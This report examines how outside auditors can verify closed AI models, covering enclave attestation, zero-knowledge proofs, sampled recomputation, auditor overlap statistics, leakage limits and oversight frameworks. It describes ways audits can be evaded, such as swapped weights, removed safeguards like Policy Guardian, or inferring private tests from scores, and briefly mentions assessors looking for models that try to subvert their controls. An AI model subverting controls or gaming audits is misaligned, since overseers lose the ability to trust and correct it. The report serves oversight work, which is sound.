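| This test ran on these weights | A certificate with hashes of the weights, the test and the result | The company may offer customers a different model |
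| Customers are using these weights | A certificate with each reply, containing the same hash of the weights | Replies without a certificate may come from another model |
| The whole product behaves as the model did in the test | Tests of the product itself, repeated as it changes | The company can change the filters, tools and instructions without touching the weights |

The pilot's procedure did not compare the weights in the enclave with those behind Google's public service. Even with all three gaps closed, it could have shown only how the weights Google supplied performed.

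Attestable Audits, the protocol from Schnabl and colleagues, can close this gap with the signed statement on each reply, which covers four things joined end to end:

H(M) ‖ p ‖ x ‖ R

Here H(M) is the hash of the model's weights, p is the customer's prompt, x is the reply and R is the audit result. Suppose the log contains an audit of weights with the hash 7c1e (real hashes are much longer). A customer whose reply comes with the same hash knows that the audited weights produced it. A compressed version of the model swapped in at a busy time would have a different hash.

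This works only for customers who get these statements and check them. A company could run enclaves for the few who ask and cheaper machines for everyone else. Auditors could look for this by opening ordinary accounts and checking replies at random. The company would also have to run its public service in enclaves. McCann-Sayles and Verma report tests in which enclaves slowed normal operation by roughly 7 to 11 per cent.

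Changing one weight in a trillion produces a completely different hash, so a company that adjusts its model weekly would need a new audit every week.

None of this covers the rest of the product. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes a customer who asks why her electricity bill was $389. Gemini searches her email for old bills, visits the power company's website and runs scripts to compare the figures. Many of the safeguards for this task are outside the main model. Separate classifiers scan the emails and web pages for hidden instructions, and fixed rules limit which links Gemini can open. Policy Guardian inspects commands before they run, and another agent is meant to require the customer's confirmation before any action with serious consequences.

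If Google removed Policy Guardian, the hash of the weights would stay the same and every reply could still carry a valid certificate, but Gemini could then run commands that Policy Guardian would have blocked. Conversely, a model that does badly when its weights are tested alone may be much safer behind good filters.

A company could put its filters and instructions inside the enclave and include them in the hash. But it would want to update the filters whenever someone got around them, and each update would change the hash, so it would no longer match the audited version. No hash can cover the websites and inboxes that the product reads. Anyone who wants to know how the whole product behaves therefore has to keep testing it.

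### Models spread over many processors

The largest models run on many processors, which pass activations to each other. To trust a result from such a model, a reader needs a valid certificate for every processor and evidence that the links between them are encrypted. If a model ran on 16 processors and only 15 had certificates, the sixteenth could copy everything that passed through it.

Current systems don't go that far. The Gemini pilot and Pour Demain's run with GLM-5.1 each used a single enclave, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's 2025 design doesn't cover the security of links between AI processors.

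The design includes a fallback for AI processors that have no enclave. The enclave on the main processor takes control of the AI processor, but data travel between the two chips unencrypted. A reader who finds a certificate for the main processor but none for the AI processors has reason to ask whether the company used this arrangement.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and other alternatives

Auditors can depend less on any one manufacturer by running an audit on several brands of enclave, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest. Suppose each brand has a one-in-ten chance of being secretly broken, independently of the others. If a reader accepts a result only when three brands agree on it, the chance that all three are broken is one in a thousand. But all three hold the weights and the questions, so a break in any one could leak them, and the chance that at least one is broken is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27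 per cent. Using several brands therefore makes sense only where a false result would do more harm than a leak.

The brands may also be less independent than they look. OpenMined's 2024 trial used an AMD main processor and the 2026 pilot used one from Intel, but both relied on an NVIDIA H100.

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust any chip. It shows mathematically that someone did a calculation correctly, without revealing the secret numbers used. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) used this idea to build a system called ZKAudit, described in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*. The company publishes hashes of its training data and weights, with a proof that training on those data produced those weights. An outsider then sends the company a program, such as one that looks for a photographer's work in the training data. The company runs it and publishes the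 answer with another proof. Anyone can check a proof from the training stage in about 10 milliseconds.

Some of these audits were cheap. For 42 cents, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues could check whether a film recommender was ranking a title lower than it should, to within 5 percentage points. A copyright check on 1,020 flower photographs cost $108. The most expensive audit cost $8,456 and involved retraining the recommender to see how a change would have affected its recommendations.

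These were very small models. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, cite a proof system that can add as much as 15 minutes per token for a large language model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, an audit of 100,000 tokens would take nearly three years if one machine proved the tokens one after another.

ZKAudit also reveals the model's architecture, and it does not detect poisoned training data, because a proof of correct training is valid even when the data is bad. The company also runs the outsider's program itself and so sees the test, which is a bigger drawback for a double-blind evaluation.

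Jin and colleagues designed AFTUNE to avoid both the computation that proofs require and the memory limits of enclaves. The company runs or fine-tunes its model on ordinary AI processors. It divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and, for fine-tuning, a few training steps. It saves the numbers that pass between blocks and immediately gives the customer hashes of those numbers. Later, the customer picks some blocks at random. An enclave on an ordinary processor loads only those parts of the model, repeats the calculation and compares the results.

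The company has to commit to its hashes before it knows which blocks the customer will check. If it tampered with k blocks and the customer checks a share π of all of them, the chance of catching it is roughly:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − π)ᵏ

If the company tampered with 100 of 1,000 blocks, checking 1 per cent of all the blocks will detect this about 65 per cent of the time. If it tampered with a single block, the same check has a 1 per cent chance of detecting it. For Llama 3.1 8B, Jin and colleagues calculate that in one configuration a change to a tenth of the weights could go undetected half the time, even if the customer checked half the blocks.

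Recording the blocks slowed the fine-tuning of a model with 14 billion weights by 11 to 28 per cent, depending on block size, and required between 179 and 304 gigabytes of storage for every 2,048 training examples. Processors also round numbers slightly differently, so the repeated calculation never matches exactly. When a model answers questions at 16-bit precision, these differences can be as large as the changes an attacker would make. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend at least 32 bits for checking answers, which doubles the memory the weights need.

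AFTUNE does not hide prompts from the company, so it cannot protect a secret test. It could still help show that customers get the audited weights, because the company sees customers' prompts anyway and the enclave never has to hold the whole model.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* is a 2026 working draft by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. It is about rival governments that want to check each other's compliance with a treaty on AI, and it assumes that neither side will ever trust the other's chips. It cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

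The proposed system would work like this:

1. Simple devices on the network cables hash everything that enters or leaves the owner's AI servers. The verifier, who is checking the owner, receives only the hashes.
2. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random.
3. The owner feeds the matching data into a sealed and guarded set of computers on its own site. There are at least three groups of them, from separate supply chains. The owner trusts one group, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last.
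4. Each group repeats the original calculation and checks whether it broke the rules. A result leaves only if all the groups agree.

This arrangement uses redundancy to protect secrets as well as results, whereas using several brands of enclave protects only results. A sabotaged computer might read the weights, but it has no unmonitored way to send them out. Both sides need to inspect only simple parts that do no computing, such as optical splitters made of fused glass.

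Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Nobody has built the complete system, and it would also need guards, sensors and regular inspections. The owner could watch everything the verifier sent in, so an auditor who wanted to keep questions secret would need further protection.

| Method | What users have to trust | What it keeps secret | Cost so far |
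|---|---|---|---|
| One enclave | Each chipmaker, and anyone who can touch the machine | Weights and test | Up to about 11 per cent slower in normal use |
| Several brands of enclave | For the result, that at least one brand is sound; for secrecy, that all of them are | Weights and test, but less reliably | A full run for each brand |
| ZKAudit | The cryptography | Weights and training data, but not the architecture or the test | $0.42 to $8,456 on very small models |
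| AFTUNE | The enclave that repeats the calculation | Weights, but not prompts | 11 to 28 per cent slower fine-tuning for a 14-billion-weight model |
| MIRI's design | One's own computers, and the guards and inspectors | The owner's data; secret tests would need more protection | Nobody has built it; the target is under 10 per cent of the hardware's cost |

Enclaves are currently the only practical choice for an auditor who needs to hide her test from the owner of a large model. Keeping the machine in a guarded building that neither side controls would help protect her against attacks that need physical access. Software-only attacks would remain possible, so she should also refuse machines running firmware with known flaws.

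She and the company should also agree in advance on what to do when a check fails. Cankaya points out that a hash can fail to match because someone cheated, because software handled an unusual case incorrectly, or because a cosmic ray flipped one bit in memory. Without an agreed way to investigate, a dishonest company could blame every mismatch on a fault, and an honest one would struggle to show that it hadn't cheated.

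## How much each additional auditor adds

A valid certificate shows that one auditor's test ran as agreed. The proposal for closed models needs many auditors so that one will catch what another overlooks. How often that happens depends on how differently they search and how deeply each can look. Each additional auditor also adds a risk that the owner's secrets will leak.

### A simple model of detection

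Suppose each auditor has the same probability p of finding a given flaw, and one auditor's success makes another's neither more nor less likely. Then the probability that n auditors all miss it is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.2, the first auditor finds 20 per cent of all flaws, while the flaws that only the tenth finds make up less than 3 per cent of the total. Together, the ten miss about 11 per cent. These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody knows p for audits of closed models.

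Now suppose that auditors can't find 30 per cent of the flaws with the access they have, perhaps because those flaws show up only when someone retrains the model. Ten auditors then miss about 37 per cent:

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.375

Twenty auditors would miss 31 per cent, and no number of them would get below 30.

The ten auditors may also have trained together and use the same tools. If they find only as many flaws as three independent auditors would, they miss 51 per cent of flaws when every flaw is within reach, and 66 per cent when 30 per cent of flaws are out of reach.

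### When ten auditors count as three

Researchers have measured this kind of overlap in panels of AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. If ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors, n judges are worth roughly this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ and stops there.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another. The correlation among them was 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. The last four models together added only 0.22 of an independent judge. Human annotators were more independent on the same material and were worth 5.8 independent judges.

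Adding a different kind of judge helps more than adding another of the same kind. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 set-ups for checking product labels were worth about 2.6 judges. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that six leading models were worth 1.9 independent judges on one set of questions. Adding five weaker open-weight models raised this to 3.8. But the best majority vote came from a panel of only three strong models, so variety doesn't always make up for a lack of skill.

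The formula describes how much a panel's average verdict varies, but an audit can succeed if a single auditor finds the flaw. A better measure for audits is therefore how often all the auditors are wrong at once. All nine of Kohli's judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Each judge was wrong about a third of the time, so roughly 2.6 independent judges would all be wrong as often as these nine were. The two measures give similar answers here, but they may not for human auditors looking for flaws in a model.

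The table applies the formula to the ten auditors who act like three. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.26.

| Change | Effective number of auditors | Flaws out of reach | Flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 30% | 66% |
| Ten more auditors of the same kind | 3.4 | 30% | 63% |
| Deeper access for the original ten | 3 | 10% | 56% |
| More varied methods among the original ten | 6 | 30% | 48% |
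| Deeper access and more varied methods | 6 | 10% | 34% |

Different assumptions would change the order of the middle rows, but doubling the number of similar auditors would still add little as long as their errors were this closely correlated.

### How far independent searchers overlap

Comparable figures for human auditors of AI models are hard to find, but other fields have some. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, by Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, four evaluators analysed the same four recordings of people trying out a product and together listed 93 problems. Of these, 20 per cent were found by all four evaluators and 46 per cent by only one.

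No single value of p fits both figures. If p were high enough for all four to find 20 per cent of the listed problems, about two-thirds, only 10 per cent would be found by just one. Probably some problems were obvious and many were obscure, though some of those reported only once may have been false alarms.

This matters for the simple model because an average p can hide the obscure flaws. If half of a model's flaws have a p of 0.38 and the other half a p of 0.02, the average is still 0.2, but ten independent auditors would miss 41 per cent of the flaws, compared with 11 per cent if every flaw had a p of 0.2.

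*The evaluator effect*, a review of eleven studies, found that experts as well as novices disagreed, and that they did so over severe problems as well as minor ones. MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations* reports agreement between evaluators ranging from 5 to 65 per cent.

People who look for security flaws in software overlap even less in what they find. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, studied more than 2,600 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, and found that a second party had independently reported 12.7 per cent of them. The blog CyberSecPolitics (2017) criticised the estimate in their first version as less believable than RAND's, which was about 5 per cent a year. Herr and his co-authors then removed duplicates generated by Google's automated testing, which lowered the Chrome and Firefox rates slightly. *The Benefits of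 Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) is a larger study, covering more than 31,000 reports on Chromium (the code behind Chrome) and Firefox. Between 4 and 12 per cent of the flaws had a second finder, depending on the browser and the type of release.

Low overlap is good news for anyone who wants more auditors, because most of what a second person finds will be new. It is bad news about the product, because it suggests that many flaws remain. Ecologists estimate animal populations with the same reasoning. If one auditor finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 3 of these are the same, the estimated total is:

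20 × 15 / 3 = 100

Together the two have found 32, so about 68 remain. The estimate assumes that they searched independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. If they used the same methods or both found the obvious flaws, their findings would overlap more and the estimate would be too low. The browser figures can't be used directly in this calculation because companies fix the flaws that people report. Chromium's developers took 81 days on average to fix flaws in stable releases, and after that nobody could find them again.

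Atefi and colleagues also found that outside bug hunters reported different types of flaw from the companies' own teams, which supports using both. But neither group's findings matched the flaws that attackers exploited, so many auditors can find many flaws and still neglect the most important dangers.

### The "many eyes" argument

Eric Raymond, an advocate of open-source software, argued for having many people inspect code: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Supporters of using many auditors are betting that something similar is true of closed models.

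Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, tested the idea on 35 bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for the flaws they report. The number of reported bugs grew as the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers had about 2.14 times as many reported bugs. This looks better than the simple model, in which each newcomer finds less than the last. However, the study compares different companies' programmes, and software with more bugs or bigger rewards probably attracts more researchers, so the result doesn't show what would happen if one company doubled its researchers and changed nothing else.

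Each researcher found only a limited number of bugs in any one programme. Discoveries also slowed after a programme's launch, roughly as 1/t^0.4, so the weekly rate in week 32 was about a quarter of the rate in week one. Maillart and colleagues therefore advise companies to recruit new researchers instead of trying harder to keep those who have already done well. An AI audit programme could do the same by replacing some of its auditors each year.

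Open-source software has also had bugs that stayed hidden for years. Heartbleed was a serious flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used open-source encryption library. According to Herr and colleagues, it went undetected for three years before two teams found it within days of each other. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites an average lifetime of 1.8 years for bugs in the open-source Linux and BSD kernels. Making code public does not guarantee that anyone will examine it, and people who do may all start with the same places.

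*STAR* (2024) warns that red teamers, who attack AI models to find their weaknesses, also drift towards familiar or easy flaws when left to choose for themselves, producing clusters of similar attacks and leaving blind spots elsewhere. Automated attackers showed the same pattern in *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), which ran up to 100 copies of one agent from different random starting points. About 20 copies were enough to find four types of attack. Running 100 copies brought the number of successful attacks to 54 but revealed no new types.

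How much an auditor adds also depends on skill. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three AI models three attempts each at finding six known software bugs. GPT-5.5 found three, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Six bugs are too few to rank the models, but repeated attempts by a model that cannot find a bug add nothing.

Software may be an imperfect guide to AI. At a workshop described on the blog Freedom to Tinker, Casey Ellis, who founded the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, said that finding flaws in AI is very similar to finding them in software. Lauren McIlvenny of Carnegie Mellon University thought AI flaws were more complex, because they can lie in the model or in any of the software around it. If she is right, a larger share of flaws will be out of reach for auditors who see only the model in an enclave.

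### How much a run of clean results proves

Most audits will find no serious flaw, and the public will want to know how much assurance ten clean reports provide. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) offers a way to calculate this. Kaur works at the research arm of APIsec, a security company.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to either 1 in 1,000 prompts or 1 in 2,000, and an auditor wants to know which. If she tries 520 prompts and sees no harmful answers, the odds that the higher rate is correct fall to 0.77 times their original value, which is weak evidence. If ten auditors each try 520 different prompts and see none, the odds fall to about 0.07 times their original value, so the additional auditors help a lot, provided that the prompts are independent. But if the two possible rates are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000, it takes about a thousand such audits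 to reduce the odds as much as those ten did.

A better method can replace many auditors. Kaur imagines a procedure that draws out harm from 90 per cent of dangerous models but only 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If one run draws out no harm, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. For the more common of the two pairs of rates, a plain list of prompts would need about 4,400 entries to lower the odds as much, which is more than eight audits of 520 prompts each. Kaur chose these percentages as examples, and an auditor would have to test a method on models with known faults to learn its real rates.

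### Auditors who pool their answers

Auditors measuring the same thing can combine their data instead of working alone. *Fairness Auditing with Multi-Agent Collaboration* (de Vos, Dhasade and colleagues, 2024) studied when this helps. The study simulated up to five agents working for one auditor, each measuring demographic parity for a different attribute, such as gender or marital status. Demographic parity is the difference between the rates at which two groups receive a favourable decision. The agents could ask only a limited number of questions, and the simulation used labels from three public datasets in place of a model's answers.

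When two agents shared their answers, the average error fell by 17.4 to 24.6 per cent. Doubling a sample normally cuts random error by about 29 per cent, so one would expect most of this gain just from having more answers. Sharing continued to help as more agents joined.

Planning the questions together beforehand worked less well. In one version, the agents divided the population by every combination of their attributes and put the same number of questions to each group. Two attributes make 4 groups, but five make 32. A group with 40 per cent of the population would get only about 3 per cent of the questions, so the estimate would be poor for the people who mattered most to the result. With five agents, the error either barely improved or got worse, most clearly in the largest dataset. The equal split caused this, so it doesn't show that all planning fails. In de Vos and colleagues' theoretical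 analysis, results kept improving with more agents when the questions were allocated ideally, but that requires knowledge an auditor won't have in advance.

Independent organisations can also get different results because their questions come from different populations. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 auditors, each with private questions for a model that flagged toxic comments. The auditors estimated demographic parity, a measure of bias that ranges from −1 to 1. When their questions were similar, 90 per cent of the estimates fell within a span of 0.14. When the questions were very different, the span was 1.81, and many auditors got the direction of the bias wrong.

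Averaging the 20 estimates doesn't solve this, as a small invented example shows.

| | Group A approved | Group B approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor 1 | 45 of 90 (50%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 0 |
| Auditor 2 | 1 of 10 (10%) | 9 of 90 (10%) | 0 |
| Pooled counts | 46 of 100 (46%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | 32 points |

Each auditor finds no difference between the groups, and averaging their results shows none either, but the groups' overall approval rates are 32 percentage points apart. If the auditors share their counts, they get the same answer as one auditor with all the questions, without revealing any questions.

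But pooled counts are easy to corrupt. In one simulation, the true difference was −0.23, but two dishonest auditors who joined the 20 honest ones made the model look fair by inventing their counts. Biswas and colleagues propose collecting the counts in rounds and giving less weight to any auditor whose figures don't fit her earlier ones. This stopped clearly unfair models from passing even when 49 per cent of the auditors were dishonest, although it assumed that the dishonest ones didn't coordinate. If an enclave signed the counts, auditors couldn't invent them, but a dishonest auditor could still pick questions that she expected the model to handle well.

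A search for flaws is less vulnerable to a dishonest auditor, since an auditor who hides what she finds cannot stop the others from reporting it. The bigger risk is false alarms. If each of ten auditors independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting a flaw that isn't there, the chance of at least one false report is about 40 per cent. A second auditor should therefore reproduce a finding before anyone relies on it.

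### What a thousand auditors could carry away together

A model with 10¹² weights at one byte each takes up one terabyte. If N audits may each export c bytes from a model of S bytes, the largest share of it that could leave is:

N × c / S

| Export limit per audit | Total for 1,000 audits | Largest share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilobyte | 1 megabyte | 0.0001% |
| 10 megabytes | 10 gigabytes | 1% |
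| 1 gigabyte | 1 terabyte | 100% |

These limits would be reached only if every auditor were dishonest, used their whole allowance to export weights and took a different part from everyone else. That is unlikely, but an owner has to plan for one attacker who controls several auditors or steals their results. The attacker might also settle for a compressed copy. At half a byte per weight, a thousand exports of 500 megabytes would be enough.

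Egress control, the rules on what may leave the enclave, therefore needs a cumulative limit for each model as well as a limit for each auditor. If the model's limit is 10 gigabytes, the owner could let ten auditors export 1 gigabyte each or a thousand export 10 megabytes each. The smaller allowance needn't make audits much shallower, since most results would fit in a few kilobytes.

The total doesn't measure how useful the exported bytes are. One per cent of the weights would probably be useless without the rest, but 10 gigabytes of the model's written answers would be about 2.5 billion tokens, which someone could use to train an imitation.

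### Small secrets and repeated scores

A limit on how many bytes may leave gives almost no protection to a secret that takes only a few bytes to state. A short list of numbers, such as 80 layers and a width of 8,192, largely describes a model's architecture. A one-kilobyte description of it would fit into a 10-megabyte allowance 10,000 times. A paragraph explaining an unusual training method would also fit easily. To protect such facts, the owner has to restrict what kind of result may leave, for example by allowing only scores from an agreed list, and has to hide the architecture from the auditor's program.

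The formula for detection also gives the owner's risk of losing these secrets, since one leak is enough and the owner cannot undo it. If each audit has a 1 per cent chance of leaking the architecture, the chance that 100 independent audits all keep it secret is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent.

Auditors have a similar problem with their private tests, because the owner learns something about the questions from every score. Suppose a company submits a version of its model that refuses all questions about viruses, and its score on a 500-question test falls from 80 to 76 per cent. The company knows that the model had been getting about 20 virus questions right. It can repeat this with bacteria, explosives and computer code until it has a fairly good outline of the test. Even an honest company will gradually fit its model to the questions if it submits many versions and keeps the ones that score best.

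Each of those scores might carry only 9 or 10 bits, well below any export limit, but if several auditors share one private test, the company can learn about it from all of their reports. The auditors could limit how many versions they score, publish broad grades instead of exact percentages, and retire questions after a set number of uses. Separate tests would protect them better, since a company that worked out one would know little about the others. Separate tests would also make the auditors' searches more varied, though the auditors would need some shared questions to compare results.

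## Choosing who runs the system and how auditors are coordinated

When auditors keep separate tests but share a few questions, people have to choose the shared questions. They also have to decide who may become an auditor, whose machines the auditors use, and what happens when two auditors disagree. An enclave can then enforce these decisions.

### Five ways to organise access

Nobody has yet run a large audit programme in enclaves, so the table shows how five forms of oversight would most likely be arranged if they used enclaves.

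| Framework | Who admits auditors | Who hosts the enclave | Who can refuse a test | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A portal run by each company | The company | The company | The company | It admits friendly auditors and turns down awkward questions |
| A market of accredited private auditors | An accreditation body approves them, and the company picks from its list | The company or a cloud provider | The company, unless standard terms prevent it | Companies shop for lenient auditors |
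| A public inspectorate, such as a safety institute or the EU AI Office | The government | The inspectorate, or a cloud provider it chooses | The company if testing is voluntary; the inspectorate if a law requires it | Ministers change its priorities, or it has too few experts |
| A programme for vetted researchers | A research funder or regulator | The company or a neutral host | The vetting body, and the company if it keeps a veto | Approval takes so long that the model is obsolete |
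| Joint testing by several states | Each state admits its own | A site that all of them accept | Any state with a veto, and the company if testing is voluntary | States hide findings from each other or block each other's tests |

A company can set up a portal without waiting for anyone else, which is the best argument for one. OpenAI's agreements of 16 November 2026 show how a company-run scheme can turn out, although they place outside assessors inside the company and do not rely on enclaves. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), Apollo Research will look for models that try to subvert their controls, and METR for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. Transluce will review OpenAI's safety tests, and Goodfire, which studies models' internals, will help to monitor training. Apollo Research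 can see code, training data and intermediate versions, but only for models, periods and questions that it has agreed with OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI in many cases approves each team member, chooses which staff they may speak to, and sets different terms for each assessor. (The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI.)

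OpenAI had to agree to the boundaries of the assessments, though METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, and all four assessors may find serious faults. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that none of the four assessments covers whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

Accreditation takes the first decision away from the company. In AI, it has so far developed mainly for auditors who check how a firm manages its AI. City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world's first global standard* describes ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for these auditors. Its publisher, BSI, warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI announced in ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* that the British and Dutch accreditation services have since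 approved it to certify companies' management of AI. Such a certificate doesn't show whether a model can help to make a pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says few organisations can rigorously assess the leading models.

In September 2026, six companies promised at the White House to have outsiders check their safety controls. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord names no auditors, sets no detailed standards for their tests and creates no government certification. A company can therefore keep its promise with an auditor and a test it chooses itself.

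Public inspectorates already do a lot of testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations when it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to OrangeSlices AI. NIST says the centre renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect directives from the secretary of commerce, so a change of minister can change what an inspectorate tests. The centre may eventually use enclaves, because it has a research agreement with OpenMined. That agreement, announced on 27 March in NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), does not oblige any company to supply a model.

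A programme for vetted researchers would come closest to what open weights allow, because academics ask questions that no company or government commissioned. Beers and Toner point to a US bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, as an example. The National Science Foundation would vet research projects, and social media companies would have to give internal information to the approved ones. A similar body could vet projects on closed models.

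Several states can also test together. NIST reports that American and British government testers have jointly examined systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes the company's agreements with both groups of testers. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes another arrangement, in which a developer tests its model once with Scale AI, a private company, and may share the results with institutes in a network of ten nations. This saves a lot of work, but ten institutes that read the same result are relying on a single audit and share its blind spots. The Gemini pilot was a better template for joint testing, since AVERI and Singapore's institute put different prompts to the same system.

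These frameworks can be combined, because admitting auditors, hosting machines and refusing tests are separate jobs. If the aim is to replace some of the scrutiny that open weights allow, the most important change is that the company no longer decides which auditors to admit or which tests to refuse. An accreditation body or a research funder could admit auditors, and a host that neither the company nor the auditors control could run the machines. The company could object to a test only on listed security grounds and within a few days. An independent panel would then decide whether the test goes ahead, though it would sometimes turn down a test that mattered.

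### RUSI's framework for secure access

The framework that Hurel and colleagues wrote for RUSI deals mainly with how a company can let auditors in without losing its model. It adopts the three access levels proposed by Charnock and colleagues to give "access" a consistent meaning. It then rates the severity of seven security risks for each of six kinds of access, which range from sending queries to reaching the computing infrastructure. Write access, which lets someone alter the model's internals, is the most dangerous kind. Sending queries and handling test results carry the lowest overall risk.

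Two of the risks are familiar from ordinary computer security. Credential compromise means someone steals an auditor's login, and access persistence means a login still works after the audit has ended. Both make the other risks worse at every level of access, and a programme with many auditors has many logins that could be stolen or left active.

The paper lists controls for each risk and says who should be responsible for them. The table gives four examples.

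| Risk | Controls for the developer to provide | Controls for both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Enclaves for access to weights; systems that block exports | Security screening of staff; session logs; a duty to destroy data |
| Rebuilding the model's abilities from its answers | Connections limited to the agreed task; review of query patterns | A ban on collecting answers to train a copy |
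| Stolen logins | Hardware security keys; more than one proof of identity | Training; a check of the auditor's security before access begins |
| Logins that outlast the audit | Automatic expiry | End dates in the contract; a search for dormant accounts |

In the paper by Hurel and colleagues, the developer provides every technical control, including the enclaves, but everyone would share a vocabulary, security standards and information about incidents. A company that followed this advice would therefore have a safer portal of its own, but contracts would still determine who gets access. The paper excludes government regulators from its scope, so it says little about how an inspectorate would fit in.

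One of the controls, reviewing an auditor's query patterns, conflicts with double-blind evaluation because the developer will learn what the test is about. Software in the enclave could instead count queries and stop an auditor who sends far too many, without showing the queries to the developer. The list also has no separate entry for manipulation of the model, even though the paper rates write access as the most dangerous kind. An enclave would help with this too, since retraining inside it changes only a copy of the model.

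### AVERI's four levels of assurance

An auditor can have deep access to a model and still know little about the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues therefore use AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how much confidence a finished audit deserves. These are easy to confuse with the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe only what an auditor can access.

| Level | Length | Typical access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
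|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions; some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that need skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access; internal documents; staff interviews | Sloppy practice; results that the company picked selectively | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
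| AAL-3, high | Years | White-box access to all models; any process or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring or hardware; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

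Brundage and colleagues recommend that all leading developers meet at least AAL-1 and that the most advanced soon meet AAL-2. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. They stress that the costs are very uncertain.

An enclave can supply only part of what these levels require. An auditor who reads every activation in an enclave has the model access that AAL-3 requires, but learns nothing about a secret training run in another building or how managers decided on a release. Running many shallow audits does not replace a deep one either. Ten audits at AAL-1 would cost $3 million to $6 million on these estimates, in the same range as a year at AAL-3. All ten would rely heavily on the company's statements, and one false statement could mislead every auditor.

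For most audits, Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor who hires specialists and takes responsibility for the whole result. This gives readers one clear conclusion and makes someone answerable for gaps. It may also hide disagreement, since the team could overrule a biologist who thinks the model is dangerous and leave the objection out of the report. AAL-4 calls for several independently selected teams with no shared dependencies, which is closer to the idea of many auditors.

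The paper also proposes an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. To limit capture, several governments could appoint and remove board members, and people from outside the AI and auditing industries would have significant representation. The body would inspect some audits by having a second auditor repeat them with the same access. For tests of models, enclaves would make this much less work, because the second auditor could rerun the first one's program.

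### The Christchurch Call deployments

OpenMined's software had served several companies and outside researchers before anyone used it on a closed language model. After the terrorist shootings in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, more than 120 governments, online services and civil society groups formed the Christchurch Call to tackle extremist content. In 2023 its initiative on algorithms ran pilots with Twitter, LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion. Beers and Toner describe what happened at Dailymotion:

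1. The company put a dataset on a secure server. It listed details of each video, such as its title and tags, with a measure of how strongly the site's algorithm recommended it.
2. The company gave outside researchers mock data, which they used to develop their code.
3. The researchers proposed to find out whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. They submitted their code with an explanation of the method.
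4. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and allowed the code to run on the real data.
5. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos.

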